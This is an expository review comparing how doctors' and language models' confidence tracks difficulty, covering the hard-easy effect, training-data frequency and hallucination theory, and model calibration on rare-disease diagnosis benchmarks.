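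Lack of feedback is the remaining possible explanation. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips found that weather forecasters were well calibrated, unlike people in most other tasks. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, hundreds of times a year. A doctor may see one case of a rare disease in a career and never learn that the diagnosis was wrong. But the 1980 experiment weakens this explanation, because feedback on calibration improved the trained adults' average calibration without changing their sensitivity to difficulty. Feedback on the hard cases themselves might improve that sensitivity.

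Some of the best evidence of a real bias comes from behavior rather than confidence ratings, so errors in using a probability scale can't explain it. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes people who had to estimate an uncertain quantity when guessing too high and guessing too low carried different penalties. Someone who is very unsure should shift the estimate well toward the side with the smaller penalty. People shifted less than their knowledge warranted, as if they were surer than they should have been.

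Still, a real bias toward overconfidence does not necessarily explain the hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues asked whether people who search for supporting evidence on hard questions are supposed to switch to searching for contrary evidence once they get more than 75% right. A general bias of that sort would raise the whole line by increasing a, but the hard-easy effect depends on b. Overlooked unknowns explain the effect better, since hard questions presumably involve more of them. Harvey (1997) concluded in *Confidence in judgment* that no single theory accounted for all the findings. Random error, selected questions and overlooked unknowns quite possibly each contribute.

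### The effect in language models

Michael and colleagues found the hard-easy effect in language models too. They preregistered their analysis and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1.

The six question sets covered true-or-false trivia, school science, law-school logic puzzles, reading comprehension, detecting false answers, and predicting how long people live. In the false-answer set, the researchers showed a model an answer, told it the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About half the answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident in them on average. Across all six sets, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct.

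Michael and colleagues built the life-expectancy set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. In a typical question, the respondent guesses at what age an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and estimates how likely that guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. The questions vary in the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

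Official US life tables give the true chance that a guess g falls within a margin of r years:

P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from g − r to g + r

Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i, given the age already reached, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Difficulty is 1 minus the value of P for the best possible guess. Each guess gets an exact probability instead of a mark of right or wrong, so luck in scoring can't create the effect here as it can in trivia studies.

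On the hardest questions, which had a 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%, so they were about 25 points overconfident. On the easiest, which had a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%, so they were about 12 points underconfident.

Models differed widely in how much their overconfidence rose with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the chat models 0.732. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest figure, 0.053. Claude Haiku 3 had the highest, 0.996, and its confidence stayed near 80% whether the margin was 1 year or 20. The two groups overlapped, since the chat model Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.192, did better than the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.327.

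The reasoning models' advantage came from judging their guesses more accurately. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability of being right, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Both types made guesses that were nearly as good as possible. On average, the reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right and the chat models' had 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have had 56.8%.

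Some models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. Excluding every suspicious answer leaves too few from these three models to conclude much. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence in only one of its 751 answers, and excluding its suspicious answers changed its figure from 0.180 to 0.177. Memorization therefore can't be the whole reason that reasoning models do better.

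The effect also appears with other models and tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks, and all 12 were more overconfident on the hard ones. Their average overconfidence was about 20 points on the standard tasks and 42 on the hard ones. The Claude model was 2.5 points underconfident on the standard tasks but 20 points overconfident on the hard ones.

### Comparing doctors and models

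The slope, the fall in confidence divided by the fall in accuracy, lets us compare the doctors and the models. Between the easier and harder cases in Meyer's experiment, accuracy fell by 49.5 points and confidence by 8, a slope of 0.16. Between the widest and narrowest margins in LifeEval, the true chance of being right fell by 82.4 points and the models' confidence by 46.3, a slope of 0.56. At face value, the models adjusted their confidence to difficulty more than three times as well as the doctors.

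The slopes for doctors and models shouldn't be taken at face value. The doctors' slope depends on confidence ratings out of 10 for four cases, and the models' on the probabilities they gave for 751 questions. A bigger problem is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is obvious from its wording. Anyone can see that guessing an age at death to within a year is harder than guessing it to within 20, without knowing anything about mortality. The internists had no such clue to which cases were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that people answering trivia questions also have no information about a question's difficulty beyond their own feeling of uncertainty, so they have no warning when a hard question feels easy.

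The study by Michael and colleagues includes a rough test of models without that help. Seven of the 11 models got fewer than half of the logic puzzles right. Those seven averaged 37% on the puzzles and 93% on the reading questions, but their confidence was 78% on the puzzles and 80% on the reading. Their confidence fell by about 0.03 points for each point that accuracy fell, a lower slope than the doctors'. GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it got 36% right, than on the reading, where it got 93% right.

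| Who answered | Harder and easier material | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Internists (Meyer and colleagues) | Two harder and two easier written cases | 0.16 |
| Untrained adults (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff) | Close and distant pairs of numbers | 0.37 |
| Calibration researchers (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff) | Close and distant pairs of numbers | 0.60 |
| 11 models (Michael and colleagues) | 1-year and 20-year margins | 0.56 |
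| Seven of those models (Michael and colleagues) | Logic puzzles and reading questions | 0.03 |

The last row is only suggestive, because the two tests differ in much more than difficulty and the row excludes the four models that solved nearly all the puzzles. But it makes the 0.56 seem specific to questions that are recognizably hard, whereas atypical presentations are hard because they look like easy cases of something else, as when a heart attack looks like indigestion.

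When easy and hard cases look identical, even a perfectly calibrated doctor can be equally confident in both. Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms, and 95 of them have indigestion and 5 are having a heart attack. A doctor who diagnoses indigestion in all 100 with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A researcher who later separates the patients by their actual condition will find 100% accuracy on the indigestion cases, 0% on the heart attacks, and 95% confidence on both. The doctor should still test for a heart attack, given what is at stake, but lower confidence in indigestion would have been a mistake. The only way to make confidence track accuracy more closely is to find a sign that distinguishes the five heart attack patients.

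Models can be misled in a comparable way. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on problems from a graduate economics exam. The models' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to whether they would succeed, and a red herring reduced accuracy most on the problems they had rated as easy. This may be partly because a red herring can't spoil an answer that was already wrong, but a safeguard that checks only the problems a model finds difficult would still miss many of these errors.

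### What a shared direction proves

Doctors and models both become more overconfident as questions get harder, so the predicted direction is correct, at least for difficulty in general. This is only weak evidence that the overconfidence has the same cause in both.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed mathematically that almost any judge, good or bad, will exhibit the effect. Across a series of tests, it appears whenever

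(standard deviation of confidence) × (correlation of confidence with accuracy) < (standard deviation of accuracy)

which is the same as saying that b is below 1. A person who fills in confidence ratings at random meets this condition, because the correlation is zero. So does a person whose confidence is exactly right for every question. Someone with an 80% chance on each of ten questions, and 80% confidence in each answer, will sometimes get six right and look 20 points overconfident, and sometimes get all ten right and look 20 points underconfident.

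Merkle also calculated how much random error judges in between could have and still be certain to show the effect. For two-choice tests whose questions range evenly from pure guesses to certainties, the limit is a standard deviation of about 41 points. Estimates from real data are between 12 and 17 points, so in practice nearly everyone shows the effect.

Finding this pattern in a model does little to favor one explanation over another, because different causes can produce it. A doctor may fail to think of a disease, while a chat model may have learned to write "85%" after almost any answer, perhaps because people prefer confident replies. The evidence for a shared cause would be stronger if an intervention aimed at one mechanism, such as failing to allow for diagnoses not considered, made confidence fall more steeply with accuracy in both doctors and models.

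## How models' accuracy and confidence change with the frequency of a fact

For a language model, a rare fact is one that its training text seldom mentions. Researchers with access to that text can measure rarity by counting the documents that mention a disease, whereas nobody knows how often a particular doctor has read about it. These counts predict the model's accuracy well. They also predict its confidence, but confidence falls less than accuracy as facts get rarer, much as it does in doctors on hard cases.

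### Counting facts in training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used trivia questions whose answers are names, such as "In what city was Dante born?" With software that recognizes names, they searched the training text of several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. A document can mention both without saying that Dante was born in Florence. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

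Accuracy rose steeply with even this rough count. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training text had about 10 matching documents, and more than 55% when it had about 10,000. Among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, accuracy did not correlate with the number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence. A model trained on many documents about a disease and many about a symptom could therefore still be unreliable on whether one causes the other, if few documents connect them.

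Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare facts are simply harder, which would mean that their frequency doesn't explain models' accuracy. People who answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple and the Wikipedia pages short. Models that received the right paragraph showed the same trend.

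The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document that matched a sample of trivia questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents, but the two models did about equally badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that frequency itself affects accuracy. It also means that models get straightforward questions about rare facts wrong because they lack the information, whereas many of the hard cases in studies of doctors are hard because they contain misleading findings.

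Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly views of the Wikipedia page about a question's subject as an easier measure of frequency that also works for models with secret training data. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or what country a place is in, and tested ten models. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 35% right overall but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, got about 15% of those right. Larger models improved mostly on questions about well-known subjects.

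On questions about a subject's country, accuracy was high at every level of popularity, because the subject's name often indicates the country.

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts also improved with model size, but slowly. Extrapolating from BLOOM models of different sizes, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. That is several million times as many parameters as BLOOM-176B has. The estimate assumes that developers change only the size of their models, but they have since changed much else.

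Looking things up helped models more than being larger did. Mallen and colleagues gave models the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search. GPT-3 answered 17% of the questions correctly only with the paragraph and 10% correctly only without it. The paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the first group and 14% of the second. Searching helped most with obscure subjects and could lower accuracy on famous ones. Kandpal and colleagues also found the largest gains on questions about rare facts, although their search tool was slightly worse at finding passages about those facts. A fact's frequency should therefore matter less for a medical system that searches good sources than for a model answering from memory.

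### Why some errors on rare facts are unavoidable

A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be an assistant. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a calibrated base model must state some false facts, at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to cases where the model is asked a question and can answer "I don't know". In that paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

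Facts seen once matter because they reveal how many facts the model has never seen. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, and statisticians know it as Good-Turing estimation. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only statement about that person. Take out one statement at random. The rest will contain nothing about that person if the statement was one of the 20 million, which happens 20% of the time. The next birthday statement from outside the collection should concern a new person about as often:

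chance that the next fact is new ≈ (facts that appear exactly once) / (all statements of facts)

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess a birthday it hasn't read, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid these errors by repeating only the birthdays it had read. But then it would not be calibrated, because it would give those birthdays 100% of its probability when they make up only 80% of real birthday statements.

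The full result subtracts some allowances:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject appears in no other training statement, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%. In the birthday example, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million. If δ is zero, the error rate is at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model comes close to this limit, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example. With only 10,000 training statements, the third term would be 0.90, so the lower limit would be negative and would not constrain the error rate.

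The δ in the formula compares the total probability that the model gives to its more likely answers with how often those answers occur in real text. It is not the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small in base models, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that the questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when these assumptions fail. The assumption that facts are arbitrary is a bigger problem in medicine. The gene behind a disease may be nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, but someone who knows what the adrenal glands do can work out some signs of adrenal failure without having read a list of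 them. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's original bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually guarantees nothing, unless one also assumes something about how probability is spread over the unseen facts.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in simulations. False statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the false statements in some cases but made the models less calibrated, which is the trade-off the theory implies. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that if a model is well enough calibrated, simple counts from its training text can be used to estimate how often it will state falsehoods.

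The theorem explains less about rare diseases than it may seem to, because it concerns facts missing from the training text. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear more than once. Yet BLOOM-176B missed about three quarters of the questions with around ten matching documents. Even if only a third of those documents contained the answer, it would have appeared in the training text several times.

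*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the likely reasons models learn rare facts poorly. Each mention of a fact adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so a rare fact causes few adjustments, and training on more common material can overwrite them. A model can also reduce its training error by learning the usual answer to a type of question and ignoring the exceptions. The theorem mostly does not apply to a disease with a dozen publications, but these explanations do.

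The theorem predicts that models will make errors, but not that they will be overconfident. A calibrated model that guesses a birthday gives the date a probability of about 1 in 365, so anyone who could see that number would know to ignore the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Each date looked like a definite answer, but anyone who repeated the question would have realized that the model was guessing. Later training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model, but less so after reinforcement learning.

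### Confidence on well-known and obscure facts

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, measured accuracy and confidence on the same questions. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B who directed films, who performed songs, and in what city basketball players were born. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's best. Confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer, not a percentage that the model stated.

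The researchers measured popularity in three ways. They counted the language editions of Wikipedia with a page about the subject of the question (the film, song or player), the editions with a page about the correct answer (the director, performer or city), and the Wikipedia articles that mention both. The third measure is close to the one Kandpal and colleagues used. The films were the best-known subjects and the players the least known.

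| Question | GPT-3.5: accuracy, confidence | Llama 3 8B: accuracy, confidence | Qwen2 7B: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 94.8%, 98.8% | 72.7%, 90.7% | 42.9%, 82.3% |
| Performer of a song | 73.4%, 94.8% | 39.0%, 79.7% | 25.8%, 78.0% |
| Birthplace of a basketball player | 34.9%, 79.1% | 13.4%, 60.1% | 9.9%, 74.8% |

All three models were overconfident on every kind of question, and most overconfident on birthplaces. GPT-3.5 was overconfident by 4 points on films and 44 on birthplaces. From films to birthplaces, its accuracy fell by 60 points and its confidence by 20, a slope of 0.33 points of confidence per point of accuracy. The slope was 0.52 for Llama 3 and 0.23 for Qwen2, compared with 0.16 for the internists tested by Meyer and colleagues.

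These slopes don't isolate the effect of popularity, because naming a birthplace is a different task from naming a director. Comparing questions of the same kind gives better evidence. Within each kind, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose faster than its confidence as the subject became better known, and the gap between them narrowed. The other two models showed similar trends.

Ni and colleagues also gave each answer an alignment score:

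alignment = 1 − |correct − confidence|

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Alignment generally rose with popularity, and usually most strongly with the number of articles that mention both subject and answer. There was one small exception: Llama 3's alignment was slightly worse for better-known basketball players, with a correlation of −0.05.

The alignment score overstates this result. A model that is 80% confident in every answer scores 0.8 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, so its alignment rises with popularity only because its accuracy does. The study therefore shows that the models were less overconfident on popular facts, but not that they were better at telling which of their answers were right.

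Familiarity with the subject of a question may have raised the models' confidence even when they could not answer correctly. In seven of the nine combinations of model and question type, the subject's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. The difference was clearest for Qwen2 on basketball, where a player's popularity had a correlation of 0.15 with confidence and 0.01 with accuracy. Some of this difference is probably statistical, since a right-or-wrong outcome is noisier than a confidence score and tends to correlate less with other variables. If the effect is real, a model could be more overconfident about an obscure detail of a famous disease than about a disease that rarely appears in its training data.

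When the models were wrong, they tended to name a person or city that was better known than the correct one but appeared less often in the same articles as the subject. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a similar tendency in multiple-choice tests. Changing how well known the wrong options were, while keeping each question the same, caused large swings in accuracy. The equivalent error in diagnosis would be naming a common disease in place of a rare one. Guessing the common disease is often sensible when a doctor knows little about the patient, but it is a bad guess when the findings point to the rare one.

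Popularity can also help predict which answers are wrong. Ni and colleagues predicted whether each answer was right from the model's confidence alone, and were correct 78.4% of the time on average. Adding the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the model's answer and the number of articles that mention both raised this to 83.7%. The number of shared articles alone gave 79.9%, slightly better than the model's confidence. Using the models' own estimates of popularity instead of counts gave 80.3%.

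On films, the gain was 12.7 points for Qwen2 but 0.4 points for GPT-3.5, whose confidence already predicted its few errors well. Still, the result suggests that a hospital could check a proposed diagnosis without relying on the model's confidence, by counting the papers that connect the diagnosis with the patient's findings. Ni and colleagues did not test this on diagnoses.

### Results for newer models

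Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested GPT-5 mini and the older GPT-4o mini on common and rare facts. They sorted the PopQA questions by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page about the answer, then compared the top third with the bottom third. They told each model that it would gain a point for a right answer and lose one for a wrong answer, and asked for its confidence between 0 and 1. A model that said "I don't know" still had to give a best guess, so these figures include those questions too.

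| Model | Facts | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Common | 40.3% | 0.073 |
| GPT-5 mini | Rare | 69.9% | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | Common | 46.0% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o mini | Rare | 78.7% | 0.479 |

Both models were less accurate and worse calibrated on rare facts. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, GPT-5 mini's average confidence fell from about 67% on common facts to 50% on rare ones, while its accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. The slope, which is the fall in confidence per point of lost accuracy, would then be 0.57 for GPT-5 mini and 0.34 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 mini would therefore adjust its confidence to rarity considerably better than GPT-4o mini, but would still be 20 points overconfident on rare facts.

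GPT-4o mini made better decisions about when to answer on rare facts than on common ones, even though its stated confidence was much less reliable on rare facts. In another version of the test, Zong and colleagues offered 0.4 points for "I don't know" and added some general principles about honesty and evidence. GPT-4o mini then withheld 72% of the answers it would have got wrong on rare facts, compared with 58% on common ones. It also gave 85% of the answers it would have got right on rare facts, compared with 81% on common ones.

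When the researchers added the principles, GPT-5 mini withheld more answers about rare facts, both right and wrong. Zong and colleagues gave no margins of error for these comparisons, so the difference between the two models may not be reliable. But the result for GPT-4o mini is a reason to measure abstention separately from calibration, because a model's confidence can be poorly calibrated on rare facts and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

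Calibration can also differ depending on which group of people a fact is about. In the test of birth dates by Chen and colleagues, calibration differed more by nationality than by popularity. Frequency may explain part of the difference by nationality too. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse on holidays in regions with less online presence. Even an average over only rare facts can therefore hide worse calibration on facts about particular countries.

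Some newer models are badly calibrated on tests of hard facts. Zong and colleagues also used SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions with checkable answers. When they asked models to state their confidence, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.635, not much better than the 0.670 of the far older Llama 3 8B. The test does not sort questions by how common the facts are, and its choice of hard questions may exaggerate overconfidence, as in the studies of doctors.

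Larger models have also tended to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of knowledge across many fields on which only three leading models scored above zero at its launch that November. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each. On the questions they did not get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 81% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 64% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all the questions and Grok 4 on about 39%.

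The two models answered the same number of questions correctly, so the difference comes from how often they guessed. Some less knowledgeable models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, had low hallucination rates, so how often a model declines to answer can vary separately from how much it knows. These scores are a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested 20 models in September and October 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which was its developer's newest model. Each model was asked to state what it knew about 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, rather than answer set questions, and its statements were compared with Wikipedia and other web pages. These sources supported 67% of GPT-5.4's statements, contradicted 5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 28%. The models left out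 much more than they got wrong. GPT-5.4's statements covered only 26% of the facts in the sources, and no model covered more than 35%.

In this test, GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular subjects than about less popular ones, but the sources supported a slightly smaller share of what it wrote about them. The results by type of subject show a similar trade-off. GPT-5.4 covered 40% of the facts about events and 14% of the facts about people, but the sources supported 58% of its statements about events and 69% of its statements about people.

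One possible reason is that when a model generates few statements about a subject, they are mainly ones it is likely to get right. Another is that the sources used to check the statements were incomplete. Giordano and Razniewski used up to 20 web pages for each subject, which contained about 41% of the information in 200 pages. If those pages leave out more about famous subjects, more of the unsupported statements about those subjects may be true.

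Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same trade-off when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. Its coverage rose from 17% to 31% and the share of supported statements fell from 71% to 54%, but the share that the sources contradicted stayed at about 5%. Because the model made about twice as many statements per subject, the number of contradicted statements roughly doubled. The number that the sources neither supported nor contradicted grew much faster.

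In this test, a model can leave out facts it hasn't learned, so gaps in what it has learned about rare subjects can appear as omissions instead of errors. It is less able to leave facts out when asked for a diagnosis, because the patient's disease determines which facts it needs.

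## Language models on rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions* gives the most detailed account of how models' diagnoses change as diseases get rarer. It uses Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 patient records from published cases. Each record gives the confirmed diagnosis and lists the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, in a standard vocabulary.

The researchers sampled 2,000 records and grouped them by how common each disease is, according to the rare-disease database Orphanet. Ultra-rare diseases affect fewer than 10 people per million, and less rare diseases affect 10 or more. The researchers analyzed diseases of unknown prevalence separately. Each model received only the list of findings and gave five ranked diagnoses, with a stated confidence for each.

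| System | First diagnosis right, less-rare | First diagnosis right, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

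The study included eight small open models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Seven got between 33% and 41% of the less-rare cases right, and none got more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. The much larger DeepSeek-V4 models from 2026 did several times better on ultra-rare diseases, but were still less than half as accurate on them as on the less-rare ones. Reasoning helped less than the table suggests, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to finish some of the hardest cases with reasoning on. On the ultra-rare cases it finished both with and without reasoning, reasoning raised its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

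Accuracy also fell within the ultra-rare group as diseases became rarer. Qwen 32B's accuracy was 45.8% for diseases that affect 10 to 90 people per million, 18.2% for those that affect 1 to 9, and 0.4% for anything rarer.

A few well-known diseases account for much of the accuracy on less-rare cases. In the full collection, neurofibromatosis type 1 makes up 405 of the 1,167 less-rare cases, and five diseases make up 60% of them. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases drops from about 40% to about 10%. Accuracy then falls twofold to sixfold from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases, instead of roughly ninefold to 25-fold.

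The last row of the table is evidence that at least some ultra-rare cases can be diagnosed from a list of findings. The program in that row doesn't use a language model. It compares the patient's findings with expert-written profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to unusual findings. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models performed worse than the traditional software on rare diseases.

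However, the program's 25.6% could be too high, because one curator entered nearly all the patient records and also wrote many of the disease profiles. The figure excludes findings that a profile took only from the patient's own case report. A stricter exclusion cuts it to 5.2%, which is no better than the best small models. On 243 ultra-rare cases compiled by three other groups, the program got 23.0% right, so 25.6% seems closer to the truth than 5.2%, although its accuracy ranged from 0% to 54% across the three groups' cases.

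### Prevalence or exposure

A language model learns about diseases from text, so a disease's prevalence can affect it only indirectly. Rarer diseases may have less written about them, texts may describe them as rare, and they may be different kinds of disease from the more common ones. The main question is how much of the drop in accuracy on rarer diseases comes from having less text about them.

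The researchers could not count how often each disease was mentioned in the models' training text, so they used the number of patients with that disease in Phenopacket Store, which partly reflects how much attention the disease has received. Without this control, and weighting each disease equally, accuracy was 15.9 points higher on less-rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones. The gap was 15.1 points among diseases with the same number of patients in the collection, and 16.9 points when the researchers paired less-rare diseases with ultra-rare ones that had similar counts. But they found only 13 pairs, too few to detect a gap smaller than about 12 points.

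This is weak evidence against exposure as the cause. A disease can have few patients in one collection and still be covered in textbooks and thousands of papers. If the patient count is a poor measure of exposure, controlling for it leaves most of exposure's effect in place. *One Score, Two Decisions* also cites an earlier analysis of published case reports in which accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer. Its researchers attributed the differences in accuracy between diseases to how often each disease is mentioned in PubMed, the main index of medical papers.

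Models' knowledge of rare diseases looks thin when researchers test it directly. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for the typical findings and causal genes of 10,892 diseases. It compared each model's list of findings with an expert list by dividing the number of findings on both lists by the number on at least one. The median score was below 0.10 for every model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 did much better on genes, recalling over 60% of them.

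But the models may contain information about rare diseases that they don't use when diagnosing. Groza and colleagues put the models' lists of findings into LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient. LIRICAL ranked diseases nearly as well with these lists as with the expert ones, whereas the same models had limited accuracy when asked for a diagnosis directly. Models seem to be better at listing a disease's signs than at identifying the disease from them. If so, some of the drop on ultra-rare diseases comes from failing to use information the models already contain, and more text about those diseases might not remove that part of the drop.

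The amount of training text about a disease probably matters a great deal, because the amount of text about a topic strongly predicts models' accuracy on trivia. To establish this for diagnosis, researchers would need to count the documents about each disease in an open model's training data, then compare the model's accuracy on common and rare diseases with similar counts.

### Confidence on ultra-rare diseases

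Models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy as diseases became rarer. Qwen 32B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 on less-rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. If all of that error is overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from about 83% to 77%, while its accuracy fell from 41% to 4%. Its confidence then fell about 0.15 points for each point of accuracy lost, almost the same as the 0.16 for the internists in Meyer's experiment. This is a rough estimate, because the calibration figures use a looser rule for matching disease names than the accuracy figures do. Still, the prediction based on doctors is correct here about the direction, and roughly correct about the size.

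Despite this overconfidence, Qwen 32B's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers well. Its AUROC on ultra-rare diseases was 0.905, meaning that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about nine times in ten. This figure is uncertain because only about 39 of the model's answers were right. Two smaller models were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.57 for Qwen 7B and 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B.

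Token probability was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on the same cases. For Qwen 32B, its AUROC fell from 0.79 on less-rare diseases to 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones. A hospital would have done worse by accepting the answers with the highest token probabilities than by choosing answers at random. One possible reason is that the name of a well-known disease is more predictable text than the name of an obscure syndrome, even when the syndrome is the correct diagnosis.

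### The limit set by accuracy

Good discrimination isn't enough if a model has too few right answers to find. Suppose a hospital accepts a model's first diagnosis only for the patients about whom the model is most confident, and sends the rest to a specialist. Let p be the model's accuracy on all N patients and c the share of patients whose diagnosis the hospital accepts. The model has p × N right answers, and the hospital accepts c × N answers. The number of right answers among those accepted can't be larger than either of these, so dividing by c × N gives

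accuracy on accepted cases ≤ min(1, p / c)

Llama 3.1 8B is right on 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, or 46 patients in 1,000. If the hospital accepts 100 of those 1,000 diagnoses, at most 46 of them can be right. Recalibrating the model or sampling many answers to measure confidence better can't raise this limit if the model's final diagnoses stay the same. For accepted diagnoses to reach a target accuracy t, the model's overall accuracy p must be at least t × c, where c is the share of diagnoses accepted. For at least 50% of accepted diagnoses to be right, the hospital could accept this model's answer for at most 9.2% of patients.

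In practice, the small models fell well short of the limit. If the hospital accepted a tenth of Qwen 32B's answers, at most 43% of those could have been right. But the model used so few different confidence ratings that 140 patients, 16% of the total, received its highest one, and only 16% of those diagnoses were right. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings varied so little that 92% of patients received its highest one.

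The limit does not apply to the DeepSeek-V4 models, which were right on more than 10% of ultra-rare cases. When ties in confidence were always broken in the model's favor, accuracy on the tenth of cases with the highest stated confidence was about 69% for V4-Flash, 76% for V4-Pro without reasoning and 79% for V4-Pro with reasoning. This is a good result on diseases that most doctors will never see, but with random tie-breaking, only one of the three still reached 50%.

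Passing the test does not guarantee high accuracy, either. The formula would allow perfect accuracy if the hospital accepted only 2% to 3% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 11% of the answers accepted at that rate were correct.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. If the right disease can appear anywhere among the five suggestions, p is the share of cases in which it does. At 50% accuracy and 10% coverage, all eight small models are ruled out when only the first diagnosis counts, but only four are ruled out when any of the five can count.

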